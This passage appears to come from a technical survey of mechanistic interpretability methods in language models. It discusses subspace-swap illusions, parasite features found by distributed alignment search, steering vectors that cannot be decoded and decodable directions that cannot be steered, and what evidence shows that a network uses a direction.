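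Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. Suppose a network represents the feature as (1, 1) when it is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent, and a later component reads only the second entry. Half of the squared length of the diagonal direction is again unread. But swapping along it now has the same effect as swapping the whole activation, which is the effect the feature has in ordinary runs. An unread part is not a fault in itself, because a network need not store a feature only where one particular component can read it.

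Wu and colleagues also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues say that subspace swaps can still be useful with additional evidence, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The two numerical examples suggest looking for that evidence by splitting the direction into the part that later weights read and the part they don't, then checking whether the activation varies along the first part in ordinary runs. The activation's component along that part is always zero in the illusion and changes with the feature in the genuine case.

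### Parasite features

This check is not always enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the network uses both parts of a direction in ordinary runs, but for different purposes. One part separates inputs by some property, and the other changes some output. DAS can connect the two even if the network never does, which produces a parasite feature.

Some versions of DAS transform the activation with an invertible linear map, swap one of the new coordinates and transform it back. In the original coordinates, swapping in the value from an activation *h*′ changes the activation *h* to

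*h* + (*w* · *h*′ − *w* · *h*)*u*

where *w* measures the feature and *u* is the vector that the swap adds. If the map is a rotation, *w* and *u* are the same. Otherwise, they only need to satisfy *w* · *u* = 1. Suppose the first entry of an activation records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (1), and raising the second entry makes the next verb plural. With *w* = (1, 0) and *u* = (1, 5), swapping a woman into a sentence about a man adds (2, 10). The push makes the verb plural, as if the network's grammar required plural verbs for women. In effect, the method has used one vector as a detector and another for steering, and then treated the combination as a single feature of the network.

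Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this for any property that one direction separates and any output that another direction controls, as long as the two directions are not parallel. The spread of activations within each class must also be small enough relative to the distance between the classes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then trained such a map on the language model Pythia-1b and found a feature that appears to make the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. The feature works well under swaps, although a competent model of English should not have such a rule.

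The second example is a plausible feature, the carry in addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9. A trained map for Llama 3.1-8B seemed to find this step. Swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, was meant to change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps worked well at the best layer. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random subspaces left it at 99.1%. The same carry detector could also be linked to changes in the answer other than 10. Later components may have compensated for the removal, but together these results suggest that the map had combined a carry detector with an unrelated way to change the answer.

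To diagnose such cases, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the output at each. For the parasite features, activations from ordinary prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the activations for each class lay in the region that produces the right output.

The angle between *u* and the mean difference is more informative than the angle between *u* and *w*, because detectors and steering vectors can differ even when the network uses the concept. If the intervention moves the activation perpendicular to every change the concept causes naturally, it probably affects the output in a different way than the concept does.

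### Steering without decoding and decoding without steering

Some vectors steer a model even though the result cannot be decoded with the unembedding. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. For the antonym vector, for example, Nadaf took the average activation after prompts with correct examples and subtracted the average after prompts without examples.

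Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 combinations. In 10 of them, adding the function vector produced the correct answer more than 10% of the time, but the logit lens, applied to the unsteered activations, ranked the correct token in the top ten for at most 10% of examples at every layer. The reverse happened in 3 combinations. A simplified tuned lens closed one of the 14 gaps on which Nadaf tried it. A nonlinear probe decoded the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so the activations sometimes contained the information in a form that the unembedding could not decode.

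The result is less surprising given that the function vector encodes which task to perform, while the lens detects the answer. A model is unlikely to represent an antonym before it has identified the task as giving one. Consistent with this, function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, whereas the lens could read answers only at layers 28 to 32. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy gave incoherent lists of tokens when Nadaf multiplied them by the unembedding.

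Angles were also of little use in Nadaf's experiments. For each task, Nadaf extracted vectors from eight differently worded templates and tested each vector on the other templates. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well steering transferred between them.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, reports the opposite case, using wrong answers to medical exam questions that Llama 3.1-8B usually answered correctly. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is reliably above chance, but only 4.9 percentage points better than the 66.7% accuracy of always choosing the more common class.

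Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code successfully steered refusals, so a programming error probably doesn't explain the failure. But erasing the information about these errors with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore seems to use something in the erased directions, even though steering along them doesn't correct its mistakes.

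Steering may have failed to correct these errors because about 88% of the mean difference for them was shared with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A fixed vector also makes the same change for every question, whereas correcting a mistake requires a different change each time because the right option differs. Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unused, unless there is reason to expect a fixed push along it to produce the measured behaviour.

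### Evidence for a claim of use

A network uses a direction only if, in its ordinary runs, the activation along that direction varies with the concept, a later component responds to this variation, and the output depends on that response. Each method in this section tests only some of these conditions. A probe tests the first, and the weights and gradients are evidence about the second. Swaps and steering show how the output would change if the activation changed, but not whether the activation changes that way without intervention.

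The most convincing evidence that a model uses a direction comes from both swapping and removing the activation's component along it. The swap should change the output as a change in the concept would, and its effect should not depend on a part of the activation that is inactive in ordinary runs. The removal, which replaces the component with its average, should harm performance on the task more than other removals of the same size. A parasite feature can pass the swap test but is less likely to pass the removal test. If the removal has little effect, researchers should check whether later parts of the model compensate for it.

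Inspecting the weights then helps rule out remaining alternatives. If a later neuron or head reads the direction, its input should change by the predicted amount when we push the activation along it, and blocking that input should remove much of the effect. Merullo and colleagues found a direction in the weights between the inhibition heads and the mover head and tested it with both removals and swaps, which comes close to this standard.

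An angle is most useful early on, for choosing candidate directions and checking whether two methods found the same vector. Interpreting it requires a chance level for subspaces of the same size, an estimate of how well each vector can be reproduced from new data, and a comparison that accounts for the uneven variance of the activations. When these are available, a small angle is good evidence that the two methods agree. A large angle doesn't settle whether the network uses what a probe detects, because the network may use a direction almost perpendicular to an accurate probe, or respond strongly to a small component that the two vectors share.
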